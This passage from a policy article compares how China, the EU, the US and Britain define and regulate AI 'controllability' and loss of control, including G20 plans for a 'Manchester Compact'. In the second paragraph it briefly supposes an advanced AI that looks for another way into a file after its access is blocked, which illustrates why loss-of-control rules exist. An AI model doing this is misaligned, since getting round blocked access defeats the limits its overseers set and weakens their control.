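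The two sides differ more in where they use the word. China's 2021 norms require controllability in all AI activities, including the bank's ordinary loan scoring. In the West, recital 110 and the Code address control in general-purpose models, and the American agencies address it in guidance on incidents with advanced agents. NIST helped define a control incident, but its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI still don't include controllability. Burnham's principle is as broad as the Chinese one, but it doesn't oblige companies to do anything.

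One reason for the narrower Western approach is that rules about loss of control are most useful for AI that might look for another way into a file after someone blocks its access. A scoring system won't do that, though it can make terrible decisions. But advanced models spread beyond the few companies that develop them. The bank's agent might have most of the abilities that worry the Code's drafters and still fall outside both the Code and Article 14.

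Governments may also disagree about which humans should be in control, since Burnham wants "elected governments serving the public" to shape AI's future.

Burnham plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, and Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposals for international standards before the group's next meeting in Miami. China is also a G20 member. If it accepted Burnham's safeguard that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, the two countries would agree on something close to ISO/IEC's two conditions for controllability. But G20 members accepted "human determination" in 2019 without agreeing on what it required, and they could accept "control" without agreeing on what that requires either.
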